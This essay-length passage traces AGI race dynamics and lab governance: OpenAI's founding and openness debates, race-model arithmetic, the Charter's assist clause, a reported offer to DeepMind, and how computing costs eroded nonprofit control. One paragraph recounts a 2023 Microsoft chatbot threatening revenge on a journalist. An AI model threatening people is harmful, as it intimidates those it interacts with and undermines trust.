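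In these emails the companies were competing for researchers, years before either had a chatbot to sell. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, fired the starting gun for modern AI, "including things like OpenAI", whose founders had watched its match and wanted to take part. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months after OpenAI's launch, so the match may have spurred OpenAI on but can't explain why Altman and Musk founded it.

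### The case against one company

A powerful AI might escape everyone's control, or it might obey its owner perfectly and make that owner more powerful than any government. Having a single, unhurried project reduces the first danger but increases the second. Musk and Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, worried more about the second. In an interview when OpenAI launched, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had a superpower. Altman expected that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as ordinary people together restrain criminals.

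Some of the distrust was personal. Musk had argued with Larry Page, then running Google, who called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014. After losing to Google, he called Hassabis an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius* as evidence.

Google's behaviour made the argument stronger than these quarrels suggest. DeepMind's founders had wanted an independent board because they too doubted that a profit-driven company should decide alone. The board met once, and three years of negotiation over a replacement failed because, Mallaby told Mounk, Google would not give outsiders power over its technology. Anyone who thought in 2015 that there was no adequate way to hold the leader to its promises would have been right.

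But the same objection applied to whoever took the lead next. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit arm of OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever reminded him that they had started the laboratory to avoid an AGI dictatorship by Hassabis. Sutskever wrote that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

### What critics said about OpenAI

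The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* in December 2015, within a week of OpenAI's launch. He imagined two researchers, one who takes extra time to make an AI safe and one who doesn't. The careful researcher can use a private lead to work on safety, but if both start from the same published designs, the careless one finishes first. Alexander concluded that full openness would let the most careless person in the world set the pace. He accepted that openness could be wise if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because it would then stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

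Someone sent the essay to Musk, and Sutskever answered it in an email on 2 January 2016. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science was useful for now, partly for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The founders had privately accepted much of Alexander's argument within weeks of a launch that promised the opposite. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

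Alexander warned in his essay of the danger if OpenAI published its best designs and a sudden takeoff followed. OpenAI stopped publishing those designs, and no sudden takeoff had occurred by December 2026. His analysis of leads was sound, but he used it to argue against openness, and OpenAI remained a rival even after it closed its research.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) took up the same subject and separated several kinds of openness. He favoured sharing safety techniques and being open about goals. He thought publishing source code and scientific results was riskier, because it could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrived. That could make it more likely that no developer could win while using a safety method that caused delay. For example, a laboratory with a six-month lead could run a three-month safety test and still win, but not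 if publication had cut its lead to one month. He also said openness had benefits, most of them in the short term. He wrote only that these harms "could" happen and gave no odds, so this too was a warning.

The blogger Ben Hoffman was blunter in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (April 2017). He thought that people worried about AI risk had helped to fund a second well-resourced competitor, which hired top researchers to advance the technology and publish the results. In his view, this left less time to work out how to make AI safe. His conclusion held only if people could do something useful about the danger in advance. Unlike Alexander, he argued that a new laboratory could do harm simply by competing, whatever it published, and this argument has held up better than the worry about openness.

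Eliezer Yudkowsky made the harshest charge much later, in 2021. He wrote that nothing Musk had done could make up for the damage of OpenAI's launch, because the launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He was judging the past, so this doesn't count as foresight, but his historical claim can be checked.

AI developers had cooperated to some extent before OpenAI launched. In January 2015 researchers and company founders met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, and both Musk and DeepMind's founders signed an open letter calling for research on it. Musk gave $10 million to fund such research. But the signatories did not promise to merge their projects or wait for one another, and Altman proposed his rival project only four months later. Musk had distrusted Google since before the meeting. Some people kept hoping for a singleton after OpenAI launched. Hidden Forces' *The God Machine*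 dates the end of the remaining hopes to the release of ChatGPT, seven years later. Yudkowsky was probably right that OpenAI made cooperation harder, but he overstated how much of it there had been.

### Safety concern as a reason to enter

A small addition to the race model shows how concern about safety can increase the number of teams.

Suppose an outsider cares only about avoiding disaster and not about who wins, so its enmity e is 0. It believes that the leader's AI would be safe with probability L and that its own would be safe with probability O. If it enters, it wins with probability q, and its presence makes the leader hurry, which lowers the leader's safety by d. Staying out is worth L. Entering is worth qO + (1 − q)(L − d), which is better when

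q(O − L) > (1 − q)d.

Say the outsider thinks the leader's AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its own would have a 90% chance, but expects its entry to lower the leader's chance to 50%. It should then enter if its chance of winning is above 25%. With an even chance of winning, it expects to raise the odds of a safe outcome from 60% to 70%. But if its own AI would in fact have only a 60% chance of being safe, its entry lowers those odds to 55%.

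Distrust of the leader's motives has a similar effect. Suppose the outsider thinks both projects are equally safe, at 0.6, but values the leader's success at only half its own (e = 0.5). Staying out is then worth 0.3, and entering is better if the outsider's chance of winning is above one in seven. It enters even though it expects this to raise the risk of disaster, because it values the leader's success so much less than its own.

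Potential founders also decide separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how, when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the one who most overrates the action is likely to take it. If ten potential founders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that they would be safer than the leader, the chance that at least one enters is 65%, so a careful leader would have to reassure all ten.

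Anthropic is a good test because its founders had worked inside the leading project, OpenAI. OpenAI's non-profit parent and assist clause gave outsiders more reason to trust it than most companies give, but Anthropic's founders still left to compete with it. Dario Amodei later explained that the group believed models would keep improving with scale, but that scale alone would not make them safe. Mallaby told Mounk more bluntly that they were a splinter group who thought OpenAI was not safe enough, as OpenAI's founders had thought about DeepMind. People who leave a company usually have several motives, and both accounts were given afterwards, but the pattern matches the mechanism closely.

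Anthropic's presence then seems to have sped up OpenAI even while Anthropic was holding back and had released nothing. Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. This speed-up is the harm d in the calculation above.

Musk's company xAI is a less clear case. He incorporated it in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they were an interesting part of it. Musk had spoken of his fear of AI since 2012, so the concern was not new. But he had also fallen out with OpenAI, and someone who only wanted time to catch up could have signed the same letter. Safety was one of his reasons for starting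 xAI, but outsiders cannot tell whether he would have started it without that reason.

A single project that had won the trust of every researcher worried about AI would still have had to deal with companies that wanted AI for business reasons. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind for such reasons in 2014. Demis Hassabis turned down its offer, which was higher than Google's, partly because he thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

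Hassabis has moved to a different remedy. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July 2026, proposed an American standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Leading developers would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among all of them. Under this scheme, no laboratory would need a long lead, and its rivals would not have to take its word about safety. About three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

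## Whether developers who trusted each other would hold back

Several laboratories, not just a single project, could have developed AGI slowly and carefully if the people running them had trusted one another not to rush ahead. They would not have needed a long lead or a merger, but they would have had to keep their word when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

### Friends at OpenAI and DeepMind

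Dario Amodei gave the clearest statement of this idea in July 2017, three years before he left OpenAI, where he was a researcher working mainly on safety. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2017) asked him how AI developers could avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety.

Amodei replied that he and some of DeepMind's founders had known each other for a while, and that they all thought about AGI and took its dangers seriously. He said conflict became less likely when people at the main organisations were friends and worked together, because they had less to fear from each other and could talk through their disagreements. He added that other organisations would get involved once they saw how powerful AI was, and that he didn't know whether the same approach would work with them. He hoped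 it would, but said it was "not an easy thing".

The race model partly supports his doubt. When teams don't know their own strength, their safety level depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If friendship halves the enmity and the number of teams then doubles, the two changes cancel out. The newcomers would probably also be less friendly than the founders.

Amodei could point to a recent example of cooperation. A few weeks before the interview, three researchers from OpenAI, including Amodei, and three from DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg, had published a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system uses many of these choices to build a model of what the person wants, tries to satisfy it, and produces new clips to compare. A simulated robot learned to do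 a backflip after about 30 minutes of these comparisons. Amodei said the collaboration was partly meant to get the two organisations working together.

Neither laboratory had to delay anything for this paper, though. Amodei told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and that his safety work might even speed it up a little. The summary published with the interview went further and presented the cooperation as a way to ensure "no race to deploy technologies before they're shown to be safe", but joint research could not ensure that by itself.

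It was also easy for OpenAI and DeepMind to be friendly in 2017, because OpenAI had about 55 staff, relied on donations and sold nothing. Even so, trust between them was uneven. Amodei was on good terms with people at DeepMind, but he did not run OpenAI, and its co-founders Musk and Sutskever feared an AGI controlled by Hassabis. This does not refute Amodei, who claimed only that friendship made conflict less likely, but it suggests that the number of organisations was not the only obstacle to cooperation.

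### The race-avoidance principle

Goodwill between individuals is fragile, because people change jobs and fall out. Several groups therefore tried to write down developers' obligations to each other. One early result was the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The list came out of an invitation-only conference of AI experts. Under its "Race Avoidance" principle, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards".

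The institute recognized that the principle would be hard to follow. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, published on its website that August, Conn (2017) wrote that every developer had a strong incentive to race because the teams that developed AI first would get the money, prestige and market power.

A developer could endorse the principle and still compete as hard as it liked, because the wording covers safety standards and not speed. The principle was also nearly impossible to break, because nobody can show that a developer has cut corners on safety without an agreed standard, and Amodei told Wiblin that nobody had yet defined what successful work on AI safety looked like. The principle may still have had some value, since a company that sees its rivals endorse the same aim has slightly more reason to think they will behave responsibly. But it did not reduce what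 a company could gain by going faster than the rest.

### What the assist clause asked of OpenAI

OpenAI's promise was much more specific: its Charter committed it to stand aside for a rival under certain conditions. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) dates the Charter's first publication to April 2018, and Time reports that Amodei wrote most of it. It appeared within a year of Amodei wondering aloud how far friendship could be relied on.

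The conditions are harder to apply than they look. The assist clause applies when another project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The better-than-even chance of success within two years was only an example of what a trigger "might be", and OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It would therefore have had to negotiate the terms with a competitor when both had the most at stake.

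Suppose a panel of forecasters gives the rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 55% chance. The rival meets the suggested trigger. But if each company's chances stay constant from month to month and don't depend on the other's, the rival gets there first only about 53% of the time. OpenAI would have to stop competing despite having a 47% chance of getting there first. The clause is easy to apply when one project is far ahead, but the pressure to cut corners is also weakest then.

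No such panel existed. The clause did not require anyone to tell OpenAI how close they were, so OpenAI would have had to estimate a competitor's progress from the outside. The Charter also predicted that laboratories would have less information, because OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing.

The Charter also names no one else to judge whether another project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously enough, so OpenAI would decide for itself. In 2018 the most plausible candidate for OpenAI's help was DeepMind, whose intentions OpenAI's founders had distrusted from the start. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to keep competing could have sincerely argued that the leading project didn't qualify.

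If OpenAI did decide to stop competing, the clause wouldn't require the leader to do anything in return, such as accept help, share its results or spend the extra time on safety. The leader would also gain less time if other companies were close behind, so a promise by one company works best when only two companies are competing. For example, if OpenAI is one month behind the leader and a third company is two months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal lengthens the lead from one month to two.

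There is still a good argument for the clause. In the version of the race model where every team's strength is public, the leader cuts its precautions because it expects the runner-up to take even fewer. If the runner-up has credibly promised to stop competing, the leader no longer has that reason and can be careful. OpenAI could make this promise without waiting for anyone else to sign, and it fitted the Charter's statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI.

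The promise only has this effect if the leader believes it in advance, and another part of the Charter made it harder to believe. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It therefore planned to compete at full strength until it stopped, and before then a rival would have seen it only competing.

### What OpenAI's policy staff expected in 2019

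In February 2019, 80,000 Hours asked three members of OpenAI's policy team, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, about races in AI development. They were fairly optimistic. Askell thought people were too quick to apply the idea of an arms race between states to private companies. Aircraft makers compete, she said, but still keep extremely rigorous safety standards, and she saw no strong reason to expect worse from AI developers. Later that year, she and two colleagues published a fuller analysis of why the usual reasons for making safe products were weaker in AI.

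Her comparison is relevant to whether rivals would each keep up their own standards. It is less relevant to whether one rival would stop for another, because aircraft makers don't do that.

Wiblin asked whether the assist clause was enough to keep OpenAI from encouraging competition. None of the three claimed that it was, or explained how it would work. Clark talked about building a community of researchers with shared concerns and putting real controls on OpenAI's own teams. He said that if 100 or 120 people couldn't accept limits on their own work, that would be a bad sign for OpenAI's chances of getting the whole world to accept them. Askell put her hope in organisations that cared more about their mission than about their own success. When Wiblin objected that this would be hard for a public company that aimed to make money, she answered that safe systems were in most developers' interest,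 but added that this might be too optimistic.

Clark said formal arrangements between laboratories would take a long time to build, so for the moment OpenAI relied on informal relationships with people elsewhere. He compared these to the Wright brothers' aeroplane held together with sticky tape, used in place of a jet that nobody had built yet. Brundage was planning a workshop for that April on tools that could support trust, such as ways to monitor who had large amounts of computing power. Such tools might eventually have helped OpenAI judge how close a rival was, but Brundage said the work was at an early stage.

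Clark also described how coordination might fail. Laboratories could cooperate in various ways until they reached a hard decision, then discover a flaw that nobody had noticed and all start talking to each other less. He presented this as a risk and gave no probability. It is a better guide to what to watch for than anything in the Charter.

On the day of the interview, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. Clark hoped other developers would try similar experiments. But Brundage said that OpenAI might have decided differently if it had known that someone else was about to release a model a hundred times bigger. OpenAI was able to hold back because it thought it was ahead, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do for a rival it trusted.

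### The offer to DeepMind

The closest thing to a test came around 2019, when OpenAI's leaders reportedly proposed to Hassabis that if either laboratory got close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two teams would then collaborate. Reuters revealed the offer in November 2025, citing four people familiar with the episode, two of whom said that an OpenAI executive made it over dinner in Silicon Valley. According to these people, the motive was to make sure that neither laboratory cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined because he preferred that DeepMind carry on alone.

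All four sources were anonymous and were recalling events from about six years earlier. OpenAI and Google did not answer questions about the talks, and Google's parent company declined to make Hassabis available. Reuters described the offer once as a joint venture and once as this agreement to inform and then collaborate, so the terms may never have been precise. Still, four sources is a reasonable number for a private conversation, and the proposal closely resembles what OpenAI had published the year before.

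The agreement would have fixed two of the clause's defects. It would have bound both laboratories, and it would have required each to say when it was close to AGI, so OpenAI would not have had to guess. It would also have involved only two parties, led by people who had worried about AGI for years, before either had a chatbot to sell. These conditions gave what Amodei hoped for its best chance. If the account is right, the agreement failed because one of the two leaders didn't want it.

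People who know Hassabis told Reuters that he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. One person said Hassabis had told staff that DeepMind's technology was better than its competitors'. Those beliefs made the offer unattractive, because a laboratory that expects a four-in-five chance of finishing first also expects a four-in-five chance of being the one that gives up its lead. A shared fear of unsafe AI didn't change this, since Hassabis could have that fear and still think the safest course was for DeepMind to win.

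He may not have been free to accept anyway. Google's senior executives had refused to let DeepMind become a separate company because they considered AI too strategically important, and they were unlikely to welcome a promise to share DeepMind's most valuable result with a competitor. It is unclear whether he asked them.

The refusal is also some reason to give less weight to Hassabis's later talk of his dream of a CERN for AGI, since he apparently turned down a form of collaboration when somebody offered it. He may well have wanted a project involving many countries and still have disliked a private pact with OpenAI. Declining to promise something in 2019 also doesn't show that he would refuse to do it if AGI were a year away, which hasn't been tested.

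### What became of the clause

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the assist clause, but it kept citing the promise for years, in weaker terms. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, OpenAI cited the clause as evidence that it had structured itself to encourage good behaviour. It described the clause as a commitment to help other organisations "advance safety" instead of racing them late in the development of AGI, although the original promise went well beyond helping with safety.

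The leading candidate for such help by then was arguably Anthropic, whose chief executive was the Charter's main author. The two companies briefly discussed merging. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board then approached Amodei about a merger, as part of an effort to persuade him to take over as chief executive. The discussions didn't get very far, though Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

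The board needed a new chief executive and was not acting on the assist clause. The reports do not suggest that it had judged Anthropic to be within two years of AGI. The episode does suggest that former colleagues could consider a merger between rivals, at least for a few days during a crisis.

It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its promise. A critic would have to identify a project that OpenAI itself considered safe, well-intentioned, and likely to build AGI first and soon. OpenAI has never said that any project met those conditions, and the clause's wording did not require it to.

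OpenAI's "stop and assist" commitment still seemed legally secure after the company's restructuring in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, listed it among the things that remained binding. Whitmer did not admire the deal as a whole, so he had little reason to overstate its merits. But a legally binding commitment can have no practical effect if the company alone decides when it applies.

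On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them. Altman promised in the same post to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he did not mention the clause or explain its absence. He also called the company's earlier worry about releasing GPT-2 misplaced.

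Altman still wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the 2018 promise in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead. It is also closer to the conditional support for a pause that other company heads have since voiced. But Altman was stating an expectation and did not commit OpenAI to cooperating. He did not specify what would trigger cooperation, or say that OpenAI would stop competing with anyone.

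Euronews concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the promise. That is probably true of how the company now works, but OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, the same month OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guided its work. Rivals have kept cooperating where it doesn't delay them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's already released models.

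## Whether nonprofit control could survive the cost of computing

A laboratory can stop competing with a rival, or spend a year on safety tests, only if its funders allow it. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all thought they could accept very large sums and still keep the profit motive from controlling their work if they found the right legal structure.

The cost of computing weakened that assumption. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a developer that wants to keep up with the leading laboratories has to pay for increasingly large runs. Donors can fund the first few, but after that the money has to come from investors or from the big technology companies that own the computers. Technology companies usually want models they can sell, investors want growing revenue, and both want a say in how the laboratory spends their money.

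A nonprofit board can hold all the formal power and still be unable to use it. A founder can deny investors votes by selling them nonvoting shares, but they can still stay out of the next round of funding. The company that supplies the computing can refuse to supply more. Employees who own shares lose money when their employer turns down revenue, and they can leave.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

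DeepMind had only one backer, Google. After DeepMind's safety board failed in 2015, its founders looked for a way to keep Google's money while loosening Google's control. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, they proposed a board of nine: three DeepMind insiders, three members from Alphabet (Google's holding company since 2015) and three independents. With DeepMind and Alphabet holding equal numbers of seats, the independents would have settled any dispute between safety and commerce.

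The founders also needed another source of funding if Google refused. Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind. But a 2018 term sheet, the written outline of a deal, provided for $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted eight months, so his pledge gave DeepMind little bargaining power.

For Alphabet, the deal would have meant paying for a laboratory in which it had a third of the votes. That made less sense as DeepMind's research improved. The talks collapsed, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report the following month.

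DeepMind's founders gave up legal control when they sold the company in 2014, so afterward they could only ask for it back. Even a signed deal might not have protected them for long, because ten years of funding fixed in 2018 would soon have looked small. Anthropic alone had made computing commitments of roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A semi-independent DeepMind that wanted to keep up would have had to ask Alphabet for more money, and Alphabet could have attached new conditions.

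### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI started as a nonprofit with no owner, funded by donations. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

That began to look inadequate in 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Ilya Sutskever explained why in an email to Musk on 12 June, one of many that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. In the past, he wrote, a big cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but this was so small an advantage that a university group could compete with Google. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so it could be 100 times bigger without taking much longer. Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments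 quickly. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive, he wrote, had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

A month later he proposed going from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used for training. He expected this to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed AGI could be built with a total of less than $10 billion in hardware.

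Sutskever did not give a growth rate. If annual costs had tripled each year from $18 million in the first, about $135 million in donations would have run out during the third year, and annual costs would have passed $1 billion in the fifth. He said funding was the biggest part of the plan that OpenAI did not directly control.

How much OpenAI needed to spend on computing depended heavily on what its rivals were spending. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, and he wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results each year. OpenAI's founders wanted to be at the forefront of AI, which they couldn't afford on donations. An organisation content to study safety on smaller models could have relied on donations for much longer.

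By July 2017, Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman proposed keeping the non-profit until the end of the year, then starting a for-profit company that would do research and make hardware. His proposal also included a later government project, at an unknown date.

They fell out over who would control the company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. When Sutskever and Brockman said in an email on 20 September that they feared an AGI dictatorship, Musk ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime, so both leading laboratories were relying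 on him as a fallback.

In their September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pushed harder on the question of control. OpenAI had no product, revenue or shareholders at the time, yet the prospect of owning shares had distracted two of its founders from the danger they had started it to prevent. They had no reason to invent this, so it is unusually good evidence of how money can affect people who sincerely care about a mission.

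In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the people he had talked to had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a non-profit, and wrote that it should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race.

Musk suggested that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. The others refused, and he left the board in February. When OpenAI announced his departure, it said it was broadening its base of funders so it could invest more in people and computing.

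On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote in an email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

Musk was right about the cost, which later exceeded any figure in these emails. OpenAI's later success doesn't refute his 0% estimate, because the estimate was conditional and OpenAI did find the resources. But he exaggerated the urgency. Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. OpenAI was in no danger of closing and was looking for capital to expand and keep up with Google.

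### From capped profit to ordinary shares

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment but remained under the non-profit board's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. In an October 2022 text message, Altman wrote that OpenAI had needed so much capital that he saw no other way to raise it and still "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the structure let the board cancel all the shares if safety required it.

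OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure put hardly any limit on the pressure to earn money. An investor who put in $1 billion would not reach the cap until the returns came to $100 billion, and until then extra profit was as welcome as it would be at any other company. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely successful.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. OpenAI said in its announcement that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Within a year it was also selling access to its models directly.

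The non-profit board used its main power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire OpenAI's employees, and nearly all of them threatened to leave for it. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and had not tried to stop a particular model, so the episode doesn't settle whether it could have blocked a dangerous release. But the board could not, in practice, enforce a decision that both the staff and Microsoft opposed.

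Investors then pressed for a more conventional company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the for-profit business and making the non-profit a wealthy shareholder instead. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could invest substantially less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

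The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that October, which means its directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint those directors and received about 26% of the shares, compared with about 27% for Microsoft. The restructuring removed the cap on returns. OpenAI says the foundation will initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

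Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise to him, whether the foundation's control was real, or whether the pursuit of profit had made OpenAI less careful. The 2017 emails weaken his complaint, because he had supported a for-profit company when he expected to run it, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's structure worked.

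### What a $30 million grant could buy

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI through a grant and a seat on its board. In March 2017, it explained why it was giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

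Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that the few leading AI companies would shape whether safety work was respectable, well staffed and heard in policy debates, and it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best examples of such companies. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (making AI systems pursue what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and basic research.

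Open Philanthropy disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreements between the two organisations, though it would not have been surprised if new ones arose.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have made it easier to talk frankly, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

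Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether the two organizations still agreed on the main risks. It judged the first point well, as OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the world, which few people would have expected in 2017.

The second question is much harder to answer. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created the capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's investment, but outsiders can't tell what he prevented or changed, because a director who quietly talks colleagues out of a bad idea leaves no public evidence. He left the board in 2021, and Open Philanthropy did not make another grant to OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was among the directors who voted to fire Altman.

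As for agreement on the risks, many of the people Open Philanthropy knew best at OpenAI left, and some of them, including the Amodeis, started Anthropic. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

The grant also came to matter less as OpenAI's needs grew. In 2017, $10 million would have paid for more than half of the expansion in computing that Sutskever wanted for the following year. By the end of 2018, if Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions a year, it was at most 1% of the annual need. In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy considered whether it might be supplying too large a share of OpenAI's funds, but not what would happen to its influence once investors were supplying far more. This omission was the weak point of the plan, though an understandable one, since OpenAI says it realised how much it would need to spend only in early 2017, roughly when the grant was being arranged.

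### Ord's account in 2024

Ord said in February 2024 that running an AGI laboratory was no longer possible "as a nonprofit, or as a side project for a rich company", because language models needed so much computing power. He said the laboratories had once been fairly academic and cautious, but the corporate partners that supplied their computing power wanted quick products and more control over the agenda.

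He worried because he thought the big technology companies didn't understand the risks of advanced AI as well as the laboratories did. He feared that they would push the laboratories into riskier releases and resist useful regulation. They might also make it much harder for a laboratory to "pull the emergency brake" if its systems became too dangerous.

Ord's example was Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, a powerful and badly misaligned system that the company had released to the public in a hurry. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord did not think it really wanted revenge, and described it as simulating a character who did. Microsoft managed to tone the behaviour down.

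Ord's overall view of AI risk was less gloomy than this suggests. He noted that unlike the earlier game-playing systems, language models were not agents by nature. They had also learned a great deal about human values from human writing, although people still had to find a way to make them care about those values. He added that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10. He called the changes since then mixed, and said that none of the book's estimates had moved very far.

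Ord had the benefit of hindsight, but he was right about the money, since no leading developer relies on donations. The 2017 emails support the mechanism he described, but they show it starting earlier and suggest a broader cause. OpenAI's founders were training a game-playing program, and did not yet have a successful language model, when they concluded that they needed billions of dollars. Language models made the costs much larger, but the problem began when bigger experiments started giving better results.

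Ord's point about control fits DeepMind better than OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind and could direct it towards products, whereas Microsoft had to influence OpenAI through contracts, money and job offers. That influence helped undo the board's decision in the crisis of November 2023, three months before Ord's talk.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI under its capped-profit structure, and they chose a different one for their own company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no cap on profit. To protect its mission, the founders gave an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect some of the directors.

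Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees who were meant to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them vote for directors but gives them no share of the profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that they would at first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three. The increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic raised, which was clever because raising more capital would strengthen the trust.

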